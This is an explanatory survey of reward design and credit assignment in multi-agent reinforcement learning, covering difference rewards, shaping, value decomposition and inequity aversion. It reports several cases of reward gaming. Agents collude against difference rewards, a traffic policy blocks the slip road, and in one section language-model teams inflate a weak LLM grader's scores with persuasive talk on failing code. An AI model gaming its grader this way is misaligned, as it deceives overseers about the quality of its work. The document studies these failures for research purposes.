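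Equal division gave poor results for a different reason. The fault was in the reward, which let single agents gain by leaving the best plan. Under that plan, an agent on the packed night receives almost nothing. By moving to a night with six visitors, it would get a seventh of that night's value, about 0.31. The move lowers the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, but the other six visitors bear that loss. Agents kept making such moves until each night had about 24 visitors. Under the difference reward, an agent would receive about −0.03 for the same move and about 0 for staying on the packed night.

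Computing a difference reward requires knowing what the result would have been without the agent. This is easy in the bar, because each agent needs only the attendance on its own night. Wolpert and colleagues also avoided having to predict how the others would have behaved in the agent's absence by keeping the others' recorded actions and removing only what the agent had influenced. This still requires a formula for G and a reliable account of everything the agent influenced. Visitors to the bar affect one another only slightly, so removing the agent's own visits was enough. But a warehouse robot that blocks an aisle changes the routes of the robots behind it, and a calculation that removed only its own movements would miss the delay.

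The difference reward doesn't solve the penalty game. If the middle is A's default action, the calculation subtracts the same amount from all three of A's possible rewards for any given action by B. Against a random partner, each average drops by 0.67, so an outer action averages (8 + k)/3 and the middle averages 0. The middle still looks better whenever *k* is below −8. With only one partner, there is little noise to remove, and the agents struggle because each has to judge an action before its partner has learned the matching one.

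Wolpert and colleagues made clear that their guarantee covers only one agent's change at a time. Suppose three agents attend one night, making it worth 1.82, while another night is packed. A fourth visitor would raise the quieter night's worth to 2.05, so every agent on the packed night has a reason to switch. But if twenty of them switch at once, the night they join is worth only 0.50. In the experiment, agents overcame this problem by choosing partly at random and adjusting slowly.

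Agents could also exploit the gap on purpose. Suppose two robots clear 10 pallets between them, and each is set to clear whatever the other leaves. Removing either robot would not change the total, so each has a difference reward of 0. If they agreed to use a method that needed both robots for every pallet and cleared only 8, each would receive 8. Managers in the laboratory colluded in a similar way under the Groves mechanism. The bar agents had no way to make such an agreement.

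### Potential-based shaping

A designer who knows that some situations are promising may want to reward agents for reaching them. Ordinary bonuses for this are risky, as the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners showed. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a certain form of bonus doesn't change which policy is best for a single agent. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) works out how that guarantee changes when several agents learn together.

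The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When an agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number equal to or slightly below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over a whole run, nearly all of these extra rewards cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁). The second step, after discounting, subtracts γΦ(s₁) and adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third step subtracts. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. With no discounting, for example, an agent that passes through potentials of 5, 10 and 15 and ends at 0 collects 5, 5 and −15, for a total of −5. An agent that goes straight from 5 to 0 also collects −5.

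The same argument works for groups. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it chooses. An agent that couldn't gain by changing its policy before shaping still can't afterward. This is true of every agent, however many of them receive shaping, so the Nash equilibria don't change.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping an agent has the same effect on its learning as adding each state's potential to its initial estimates for that state. A single agent in a fixed environment will eventually correct its initial estimates, so they affect only how long it takes to find the best policy. In a group, an agent's early choices also determine what its partners experience and learn. By the time the estimates are accurate, the agents may have settled on a different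 equilibrium than they would have without shaping.

The experiment used a game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option, with a reward of 9, and a state where both agents must choose the same action. Matching there earns a reward of 10, and mismatching brings a penalty of 10. Over 100 runs, agents reached the best outcome 72 per cent of the time without shaping, every time with potentials that favoured matching, and never with potentials that favoured mismatching. In the last case, they settled on the safe option. They didn't settle on mismatching, even though it had the highest potential, because it isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

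Another group received ordinary bonuses of 10 points for entering the matching state and 30 for a mismatch, and nothing took those points back. A mismatch brought 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match 10 + 10 = 20, and the safe option 9. These agents learned to mismatch, which was gaming because it earned them the highest score. The agents with bad potentials failed to learn the best plan, even though the best outcome still scored highest for them.

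All this depends on having a good potential, and Devlin and Kudenko acknowledged in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that how to find one was still an open question. They tried deriving potentials from planning knowledge about the task. The 2011 proof also assumed that potentials stay fixed during learning, a limitation they addressed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012).

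Potentials that depend only on the state can't help in the penalty game, because it has a single state and every action would earn the same extra reward. They also can't stop free riding, because a warehouse robot under the own-share reward would still gain exactly as much from idling. To make joint carrying an equilibrium, a designer has to add a term that changes the equilibria, such as a fine for idling. Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee doesn't cover such terms.

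## Deep-learning teams under one shared reward, from 2017

The agents in the 1998 games kept a table with one number for each action. Researchers later replaced such tables with neural networks, which can estimate the value of an action in a situation the agent has never met. Teams could then learn far more complicated games, but the team reward still didn't show which agent had earned it. Difference rewards could show this, but in many tasks they can't be calculated. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to work out each agent's share from the team reward alone. They hoped this would solve several problems, including that of the lazy agent.

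### Lazy agents

Laziness starts when one agent learns a useful routine before its teammate does. The teammate's exploration gets in the way and lowers the team reward, so the teammate learns to keep still. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. If the better player scores with 30 per cent of its shots and the weaker one with 10 per cent, every shot the weaker player takes in place of the better one reduces the team's total by 0.2 goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice that might have made it as good.

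A free rider gains by avoiding effort, but when agents share a plain team reward and none is penalized individually for working, an idle agent gains nothing. In Fetch, one of the games in the study, the team earns 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 when the agent brings it back. Both agents receive 80 points if one makes ten trips while the other idles, and 160 if each makes ten trips. Once both are working, neither can gain by stopping, so laziness here is a learning failure.

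The lazy agents appeared when a single network chose the actions of both players. Training each agent separately on the team reward caused a different problem. Each agent saw only a small area around itself, so one wandering in a corner could receive 5 points for a delivery its teammate made out of sight, and it had no way to tell that its wandering hadn't earned them.

Value decomposition keeps the single team reward but splits the estimate of future reward into one part per agent:

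Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here h₁ is what agent 1 has observed so far and a₁ is its action. Training compares the sum with the reward the team goes on to receive, and adjusts both parts to reduce the error. Suppose agent 2 is about to deliver an object that agent 1 can't see. Agent 1's observations don't predict the 5 points, so only Q₂ can account for them. In a trained pair playing Fetch, agent 2's part rose sharply just before a delivery. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, without needing to know the other's.

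Sunehag and colleagues tested this on seven two-player tasks, running each method ten times per task, for 50,000 episodes each time. Teams with value decomposition did much better than separately trained agents or a single network choosing for both. But laziness persisted in the hardest version of Fetch, where the agents had to share one corridor. It disappeared when both agents used the same network weights, so that whatever one learned, the other learned too. Agents that shared weights and also received a label for their role learned this version perfectly. Sharing weights caused problems in a game where one agent's apples were worth ten times as much as the other's, because the two agents needed very different estimates.

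### Lone captures that cost the whole team

A sum of separate parts has no term for what two agents achieve by acting together. When both agents choose at random in the penalty game, the sum that best fits the rewards ranks each action by its average reward against a random partner. Agents that follow this ranking choose the middle action whenever *k* is below −8, as the simpler learners did. QMIX, a popular successor from 2018, combines the parts more flexibly but still requires that raising one agent's part never lowers the total. An agent's best action therefore can't depend on what its partner is doing at that moment.

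Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, showed how much this matters in a hunting game. Eight agents chase eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two agents next to the same prey must both choose "catch" to capture it, which earns the team 10 points and removes both hunters from the grid. A team can therefore make at most four captures, for 40 points. If one agent tries alone, the whole team receives a penalty.

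Value decomposition solved the game without a penalty, became less reliable as the penalty rose, and failed completely at 1.5 points. At 2 points, value decomposition, QMIX and separately trained agents all ended with a return of 0. The hunters had stopped trying to catch anything, even though the penalty was only a fifth of the reward for a capture. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used a similar game, describes a typical result in which all the hunters crowd into a corner.

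Unlike the idle warehouse robots under the shared penalty, the hunters had failed to learn. Avoiding the prey earns 0, while coordinated hunting earns up to 40 and never incurs the penalty. No hunter could earn more by abandoning a coordinated capture.

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, worked out when this happens with two hunters beside a prey. Let a capture earn *r*, a lone attempt cost *p*, and the partner attempt a capture with probability *q*. Leaving aside later rewards, an agent's two options are worth:

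- **Attempt:** q·r − (1 − q)·p
- **Hold back:** −q·p, because the partner's lone attempt costs the whole team.

Attempting looks worse whenever r < p(1/q − 2). If the partner attempts a third of the time, the penalty must exceed the capture reward to discourage the agent, but if the partner attempts one time in ten, it only has to exceed an eighth of the reward. If the partner attempts at least half the time, no penalty is large enough. An agent that attempts less often therefore makes attempting look worse to its partner, and both may stop.

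The threshold falls much further when a capture needs more hunters. With three, the same reasoning gives r < p(1 − 2q)/q². If each of the other two attempts a capture one time in ten, a penalty of 0.0125 is enough to remove the incentive to try for a reward of 1.

Gupta and colleagues tested penalties of about this size in a game where eight agents hunted three prey. Each capture needed at least three hunters and earned 1 point, while an attempt by only one or two lost 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 or 0.016 points. Value decomposition still solved the game at 0.004. It failed to learn the game at the three higher penalties, as did QMIX and four newer methods, even though 0.008 is less than 1 per cent of the capture reward.

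In one of two ways to recover, Böhmer and colleagues added a value for each pair of agents' actions to the sum, so the network could represent "we both catch" separately from "I catch". With all pairs included, every run solved the game at a penalty of 2. With only some pairs, some runs came close to the best result and others ended at 0, possibly because the hunters that happened to make the early captures weren't paired with each other. The method requires agents to exchange messages before they act, which some tasks don't allow.

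Gupta and colleagues kept the simple sum and changed how the agents explored. Their agents learned many versions of the game at once, each with slightly different rewards, and often acted as if they were in a version they had already solved. Some versions had light penalties, so the agents practised coordinated captures there, which helped them in the harder ones. The agents solved the game at all four penalties. The method requires the designer to know which events the reward counts and how much each is worth.

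Gupta and colleagues tried something close to training with a low penalty and raising it later. They took teams that had solved the game at a penalty of 0.004 and tested them, without further training, at 0.2 and 0.5. Teams trained with their own method coped. Those trained with the other methods did badly because they had learned to capture prey under a penalty too small to teach them to avoid failed attempts.

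Standard tests could easily miss this. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of battles from the game StarCraft II, deliberately left out any penalty for losing one's own units. When Gupta and colleagues added a penalty that weighted the team's losses equally with the enemy's, several leading methods failed on many of the maps, including one map rated easy in the benchmark.

### A team score that measures the wrong thing

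In the hunting games, the behaviour the designer wanted earned the highest score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built rewards for which this was not true. In one example, a learned policy controls some of the cars on a simulated motorway, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The designer wants a short average journey time, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars.

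Small networks learned to merge from the slip road, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous motorway cars no longer had to make room, but it made the average journey much longer because the stopped cars never got through.

Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is waiting to join, each with 10 km to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 500 seconds. If it stays put, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 400 seconds, so the average speed rises to 22.5 even with the stopped car counted as 0. But if the tenth car's whole journey, including the wait, takes an hour, the average journey time rises from 500 seconds to 720. Every extra minute of waiting adds to the average journey time, whereas a stopped car can lower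 the average speed only so far, however long it waits.

This was gaming, because blocking the slip road scored higher than merging on the reward as written. One policy controlled all the cars, so they didn't learn separately, and no car chose to sacrifice itself. But a team reward computed as an average can encourage sacrificing one member whenever many others can each gain a little from that member's large loss.

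Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four settings and found that five of them lowered the result the designer cared about. In four of those five cases, the result dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so tests on small networks would have given little warning.

A designer could reasonably have chosen average speed. *Correlated Proxies* examined the same kind of traffic simulation and found that speed and journey time were correlated when the controlled cars drove much as people do, but that the correlation broke down when training pushed speed as high as it could. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty when the trained policy visits different situations, or acts differently in them, than a reference policy such as ordinary driving. This improved the true result in all the environments tested.

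Liu and colleagues went further in 2026 by preparing for the worst. They assumed only that the proxy has a known correlation, *r*, with the true reward under the reference policy, and worked out how bad the true reward could then be. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the new policy's true gain over it is at least:

r·E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

*E* is the gain on the proxy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference. Suppose *r* is 0.8, and ordinary drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stopped on the slip road. A policy that spends half its time stopped there, and divides the rest as they do, has a χ² of about 24. If it raises speed by one standard deviation, its guaranteed gain is about −2.1, compared with 0 for normal driving. Training on this guarantee rather than speed would therefore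 favour normal driving. In five test environments, their method gave better worst-case results than the earlier remedy.

Both remedies depend on a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. If a team has a lazy member, using the team's current behaviour as the reference would discourage that member from starting to work.

A more common response to an exploit is to add a penalty for it. Pan and colleagues mention OpenAI's hide-and-seek game (2019), in which teams of agents hid or searched among movable boxes and ramps. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly, which kept them from being found without any of the hiding the designers wanted. A large enough penalty makes leaving score lower than staying, but it doesn't prevent exploits inside the play area.

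### Leaving the key for someone else

Agents can also fail to help when they lose nothing by helping. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) placed two agents in a small grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 if both doors open. To earn this shared reward, the agent that finds the key first must use it and then drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and the second agent gets no signal that the first has left the key behind, so Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift.

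Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, with ten runs each. In the version published in 2026, they reported that agents trained by every method opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained by value decomposition, QMIX and two related methods stopped dropping the key altogether. Agents trained by some other methods opened their own doors and then kept the key.

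An agent that keeps the key after opening its door ends with 0.5, and its partner gets nothing. If it drops the key and the partner uses it, both end with 1.5. The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, even if the partner never finds it, so a perfectly selfish agent would have dropped it too. The agents had therefore failed to learn the higher-scoring behaviour and were not free riding.

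An agent that drops the key before opening its own door may lose its 0.5 reward. If it drops the key afterwards, it gets no extra reward until its partner has learned to find the key and the correct door. Early in training, then, dropping the key mostly coincides with low rewards. In the 2025 preprint, agents drop the key some of the time at first and then settle on holding it.

Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Telling them their last action helped, but only when they were trained separately with policy gradients, a basic method that makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely. These agents could connect the later reward with having dropped the key, and they opened both doors much more often than random agents, though their success varied widely. The more elaborate methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards then added a correction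 to account for the partner's changing behaviour, which also affects the shared reward. The steadiest version used only the agent's own policy, but it requires the designer to separate the individual and collective parts of the reward.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), one of the methods that failed, credits each agent in much the same way as a difference reward. Dropping a key for a partner changes nothing if the partner wouldn't have picked it up, so this kind of credit can't reward a gift until the partner has learned to use it.

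### Language-model teams and a weak grader

Counterfactual credit did better in an experiment where the problem was reward gaming. For *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, an unreviewed student project at Stanford in 2026, Park trained teams of three language models, each with 8 billion parameters, to solve programming problems together in a group chat. The only reward was a score from 0 to 1, given by a 3-billion-parameter model that read the chat and the finished code. Park ran separate tests to check whether the code worked. The scoring model never saw these tests, and Park kept the results out of training.

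Park compared three ways to divide the grader's score:

- **Full score:** every agent receives the team's score.
- **Separate grades:** the grader also scores each agent's contribution, and the agent receives that score.
- **Counterfactual credit:** the agent receives the team's score minus the score after its own contribution has been generated afresh, with the others' contributions unchanged.

Each rule had five training runs of 240 steps. The results below are for 50 problems that the teams hadn't seen in training. The gap is the grader's score minus the share of programs that passed.

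| Rule | Share of programs that passed | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Full score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Teams with the full score were gaming the grader. Across all the experiments, programs that passed the tests earned an average of 0.73, so a team that always wrote correct code could expect about that much. The full-score teams averaged 0.75 even though half their programs failed. Failed programs across the experiments earned 0.61 on average, and the grader's explanations often praised the team's discussion and teamwork. The grader gave 0.8 to a program meant to count how often one string occurs in another, although the program missed overlapping occurrences and failed the test.

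It is less clear why counterfactual credit helped. Park argues that it ties each agent's reward to its real effect. But it measures the agent's effect on the grader's score, so an agent that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 by making bad code look convincing still gets credit for 0.3. The agent does not, however, get credit for a generous score its teammates had already secured, which may have reduced the incentive to add more persuasive talk.

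The counterfactual teams may also have had a weaker training signal to raise the grader's score. In this set-up an agent's credit multiplies its training signal, so an agent whose contribution hardly changed the score would hardly change its behaviour. This could partly explain why their gap was smaller, since more training against a flawed reward tends to produce more gaming. It can't be the whole explanation if the teams' improvement in training was real, because their pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 rise under the full score.

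The statistical evidence is also stronger for a difference in the gap than for a difference in code quality. The gap differs by about 2.6 standard errors between the full score and counterfactual credit, while the pass rate differs by only about 1.5. Full-score teams had a larger gap than a single agent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Park also looked for free riders by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. The grader's score changed by at most 0.03 in every team, which Park took as a sign of little free riding. But replacing an agent that contributed nothing useful would also barely change the score, so the test can't rule out free riders. Replacing each agent in turn and checking whether the code still passed would show more clearly whether one model was doing the work.

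## Agents rewarded for not being ahead or behind, from 2018

Instead of using a team reward, designers can also let each agent keep its own earnings but deduct points when it earns more or less than the others. The idea comes from economics, where it helped explain why people sometimes pay to punish free riders.

### A formula for envy and guilt

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) discusses experiments in which people could pay into a common pot. Each unit paid in returned less than one unit to the payer but more than one unit to the group. In studies covering 1,042 people, 73 per cent paid in nothing in the last round. Yet when players could pay to punish one another, about 80 per cent paid in everything they had. A purely selfish player would never spend money on punishment, so self-interest alone can't explain the difference.

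Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of *n* where player *i* earns xᵢ, that player's satisfaction, or utility, is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The weight α applies to the amounts by which others are ahead of a player, and β to the amounts by which they are behind. The two are usually called envy and guilt. A player compares itself with each of the others but ignores inequality among them.

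Fehr and Schmidt kept the guilt weight below 1. At 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. At 1, it would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce its lead, which they found implausible. They saw no reason to cap the envy weight. A player who is behind and has an envy weight of 4 will give up a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

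In the pot game, players envy only free riders. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so a player can get ahead only by paying in less. Learning agents often play games where players can get ahead in other ways.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the formula into a reward for such agents. They first had to deal with timing. Two agents that take turns eating apples are equal over time but unequal at every step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade:

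eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent *j*'s ordinary reward at step *t*, and γλ is a number below 1 that sets how slowly old rewards fade. At every step, each agent receives its ordinary reward minus envy and guilt terms calculated from the smoothed rewards. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05.

The guilt weight β has a larger effect than its size suggests, because an agent is penalized for the same apple at many steps. If γλ is 0.95, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.95 at the next step, 0.9025 at the one after, and so on, for a total of 20. An agent that stays ahead by that one apple loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 to guilt, which equals the reward for eating it. Fehr and Schmidt's limit on β therefore doesn't carry over directly to agents with smoothed rewards.

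### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games, both social dilemmas. In each game, an agent earns 1 point for every apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a river that steadily fills with waste. More waste means fewer new apples, and above a certain level none grow. Each round starts just above that level, so no agent can earn any reward until one leaves the field to clean the river. Each agent earns more by eating apples while others clean.

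In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are close by. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of producing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2 per cent if there are two, 0.5 per cent if there is one, and zero if there are none. An agent gains by taking the last apple in a patch, but that patch then stays bare for the rest of the round.

Agents in both games can also fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points and costs the user 1. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. The effect of adding envy or guilt depended on the game:

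| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large improvement; two of the five agents cleaned steadily | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement when all five agents had it | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In Cleanup, an agent with guilt can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces more apples for agents that are behind. An envious agent can fine agents that stay in the field, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to them. Harvest requires agents to hold back rather than do extra work, and a fine there comes at about the moment an agent takes too much.

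The envy and guilt penalties appear to work in large part because they are immediate. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The damage from overharvesting shows up only much later, so selfish agents have trouble connecting it to what they did.

Fehr and Schmidt's theory helps explain why one envious agent was enough in Harvest. They proved that a single player who cares enough about inequality can keep everyone contributing to the pot, if punishing others takes little from the punisher. With five players and an envy weight of 5, the punisher must give up less than about 0.21 points for each point it takes away. An agent using Harvest's beam gives up only 0.02.

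But this policing was very wasteful. Each fine destroys 51 points, so it benefits the group only if it saves more than 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that the envious agents produced cooperation in a "grossly inefficient manner", with huge losses to fines.

### Fines that pay whatever the other agent did

The envy term doesn't depend on how the other agent got ahead. Suppose A has earned 2 and B has earned 10, and both have an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. The table shows the results of Fehr and Schmidt's one-off formula, without smoothing, if A fines B and B then fines A.

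| | A's earnings | B's earnings | Total | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine | 2 | 10 | 12 | −38 | 9.6 |
| After A fines B | 1 | −40 | −39 | −1.05 | −245 |
| After B fines A | −49 | −41 | −90 | −89 | −41.4 |

At the start, A is 8 points behind, so its utility is 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. The fine leaves A with earnings of 1 and puts it 41 ahead, for a utility of 1 − 0.05 × 41 = −1.05. The fine therefore raises A's utility by almost 37 points while lowering total earnings from 12 to −39.

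These numbers are the same whether B got its 10 points by stripping a patch bare or by harvesting carefully. In this example, A would gain from fining B even if it were only one apple behind. If the designer wanted cooperation, fining a careful harvester is gaming, because it scores higher than leaving that agent alone. It is also levelling down, because it makes A better off only in comparison with B.

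B then gains by fining A back, which puts A behind again (last row) and gives it a reason to fire once more. An agent that expected this might not fire in the first place, because retaliation lowers its utility from −38 to −89. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the danger of retaliation keeps policing agents from fining one another, so they mainly fine overharvesters.

Envy helped in Harvest despite this flaw, perhaps because all five agents earned the same amount per apple. An agent that was ahead had usually eaten more, so being ahead was a reasonable proxy for taking too much.

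In another of their games, Take apples, the proxy had nothing to do with cooperation. Two agents are in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right. The agent on the right can press a button that removes any apples the other hasn't yet collected. Pressing it gains no apples, and the agent on the left has done nothing to deserve the loss. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but envious ones did. Hughes and colleagues built the game to check that their agents reproduced human dislike of inequality, so this result was a success for them, but it would be a failure for a designer who had added envy to make agents cooperate.

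### Guilty agents are easy to exploit

Guilt doesn't lead to fines, but Hughes and colleagues admitted that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable", and pointed out that cooperation required every agent in the group to have guilt. An agent without guilt can stay in the field and eat the apples that the cleaners make possible. A cleaner with guilt but no envy isn't penalized for being behind, so it has no reason to retaliate.

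Adding envy doesn't solve this if agents can't punish one another. In Fehr and Schmidt's pot game with five players, if each unit paid in returns less than 0.5 units to each player, one selfish player is enough to stop everyone from paying in. This holds however much the other four care about fairness, because they would resent the free rider's advantage more than they would enjoy being equal with one another.

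Even the successful groups in Cleanup relied on the same two agents to do the cleaning. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) call this a variant of the lazy agent problem. A few agents give up eating and do the public work, and they keep doing it even when the make-up of the group changes completely.

### Aiming for a particular split

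McKee and colleagues tried a different term, which they based on an idea from social psychology called social value orientation. It describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. The designer gives each agent a target angle, and the agent loses points when the actual split is different:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |target angle − θ|

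At an angle of 0°, the agent gets everything; at 45°, it gets as much as the others do on average; and at 90°, the others get everything. The weight *w* sets how much the term counts. As in the earlier work, McKee and colleagues smoothed the rewards first.

The angle depends only on the ratio between rewards. Two agents with 1 point each are at 45°, and so are two with 100 each. Two agents that have each lost 40 are also at 45°, because the minus signs cancel. Only the agent's ordinary reward distinguishes both agents doing well from both doing badly.

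McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played five at a time. The figures are average total rewards in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches.

| Target angle | Harvest with patches | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All agents at 0° (selfish) | 587.6 | −9.9 |
| All agents at 45° (equal) | 665.9 | 1.1 |
| All agents at 90° (altruistic) | 1,552.7 | 563.8 |
| Mixed, with an average of 75° | 1,167.9 | 1,938.5 |

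Agents that aimed for equality earned almost nothing in Cleanup, probably because the term discourages any agent from cleaning first. While nobody cleans, nobody earns, so there is no inequality to correct. If one agent cleans while the rest eat, its angle is 90°, which is 45° from its target, whereas an altruistic agent would be exactly on target. The two idle robots with a bonus for equal scores had a similar problem. However, McKee and colleagues chose *w* by testing only altruistic agents, so a different weight might have suited the equality-seekers better.

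The altruistic groups earned high total rewards, but a small share of the agents received most of the reward. Mixed groups did much better in Cleanup, though not in Harvest.

A later study of mixed groups, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), did not smooth rewards over time. Smoothing is less necessary in one of its games, where eating a mushroom immediately affects other players' rewards. In a game like Harvest, without smoothing, the reward angles of two agents that took turns eating would swing between 0° and 90° and never reach 45°, even though their total rewards were equal.

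### When agents earn different amounts for the same work

Envy and social value orientation both treat an agent that is ahead as having taken too much. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some agents are ahead only because they earn more for the same behaviour.

Demir and colleagues used a Harvest game with ten agents. Five earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. In this version, the beam removes the agent it hits from the game for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. They compared selfish agents with agents that had either inequity aversion or a target angle of 45°.

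The selfish agents overharvested, and the low-reward ones attacked more often. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. They were always behind, and the envy term penalised them heavily for it. The high-reward agents took all the remaining apples.

With the 45° target, the group earned more and had fewer agents out of the game, but the low-reward agents seemed to target the high-reward ones. Demir and colleagues inferred this from a measure called peace, which reflects how many agents of each type are in play at any time. Both types hit others equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. This suggests targeting but doesn't prove it, because an agent that spends more time among the apples is easier to hit. Demir and colleagues used the agents' positions in this way to explain the peace scores under inequity aversion. A count of which agents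 hit which would show whether the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward ones.

The two failures look different under the test of comparing scores. Suppose that a low-reward and a high-reward agent would each eat 10 apples. Here are three things the low-reward agent might do, with the same weights as in the fining example:

| Low-reward agent's behaviour | Earnings (low, high) | Low agent's utility with inequity aversion | Low agent's distance from 45° |
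|---|---|---|---|
| Eats its 10 apples | 5, 15 | −45 | 27° |
| Stands still | 0, 15 | −75 | 45° |
| Eats, and keeps the other agent to 5 apples | 5, 7.5 | −7.5 | 11° |

Attacking scores best under either term, so a low-reward agent that attacks its richer neighbour is gaming the reward. Standing still scores worst because it widens the gap. This order holds for any positive envy weight, so the agents that stopped moving had probably failed to learn something better. One possible cause is that a low-reward agent loses points at nearly every step whatever it does, which makes the small benefit of eating an apple hard to learn.

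Demir and colleagues also tested a two-player game called Coins. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but picking up one of the other player's colour makes that other player lose 2. Selfish agents took every coin they could reach and scored about zero. This is expected because, if half the coins are the wrong colour, each coin taken gives one player 1 point and takes an average of 1 from the other. In a version with unequal rewards, inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though the agents, especially the high-reward one, still struggled to cooperate fully. The 45° target was only slightly better than no term.

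When five of the ten agents in Harvest had a beam with a wider reach, inequity aversion raised everyone's returns but widened the gap in returns between the two types of agent.

### Comparing each agent with its own best

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues proposed comparing how well agents are doing by their own standards. They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds 5 years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets 5 years and the partner gets 3. The betrayer has done better by this measure despite the longer sentence, because 5 years is the betrayer's best possible result and 3 years is the partner's worst.

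For learning agents, the calculation replaces each smoothed reward with its position between the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far in the round:

position = (e − lowest e) / (highest e − lowest e)

An agent at its own peak has a position of 1, whether it earns 0.5 or 1.5 per apple. The envy, guilt and angle terms use these positions, while the agent's ordinary reward stays the same.

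Demir and colleagues also let a designer give more weight to the fairness term for agents whose actions have larger effects. In their version, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at every step. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's rewards and updates it when that agent is in view. Otherwise, it relies on the most recent information from the agents it can see.

With all three changes, both types of agent in Harvest harvested actively, and the gap in the peace measure disappeared. In Coins, agents learned to collect mainly coins of their own colour, and did so faster than with the original terms. The main comparison tests the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

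This repair gives agents some control over the standard they are measured against. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is now 4, after a low of 0 and a high of 10. Its position is 0.4, but would be 1 if its smoothed reward had never gone above 4. If another agent is at 1 and the envy weight is 5, the first agent loses 3 points at this step that it would have kept without the earlier peak. An early loss also changes an agent's position. If the first agent's low had been −10 instead of 0, its position would be 14/20, or 0.7.

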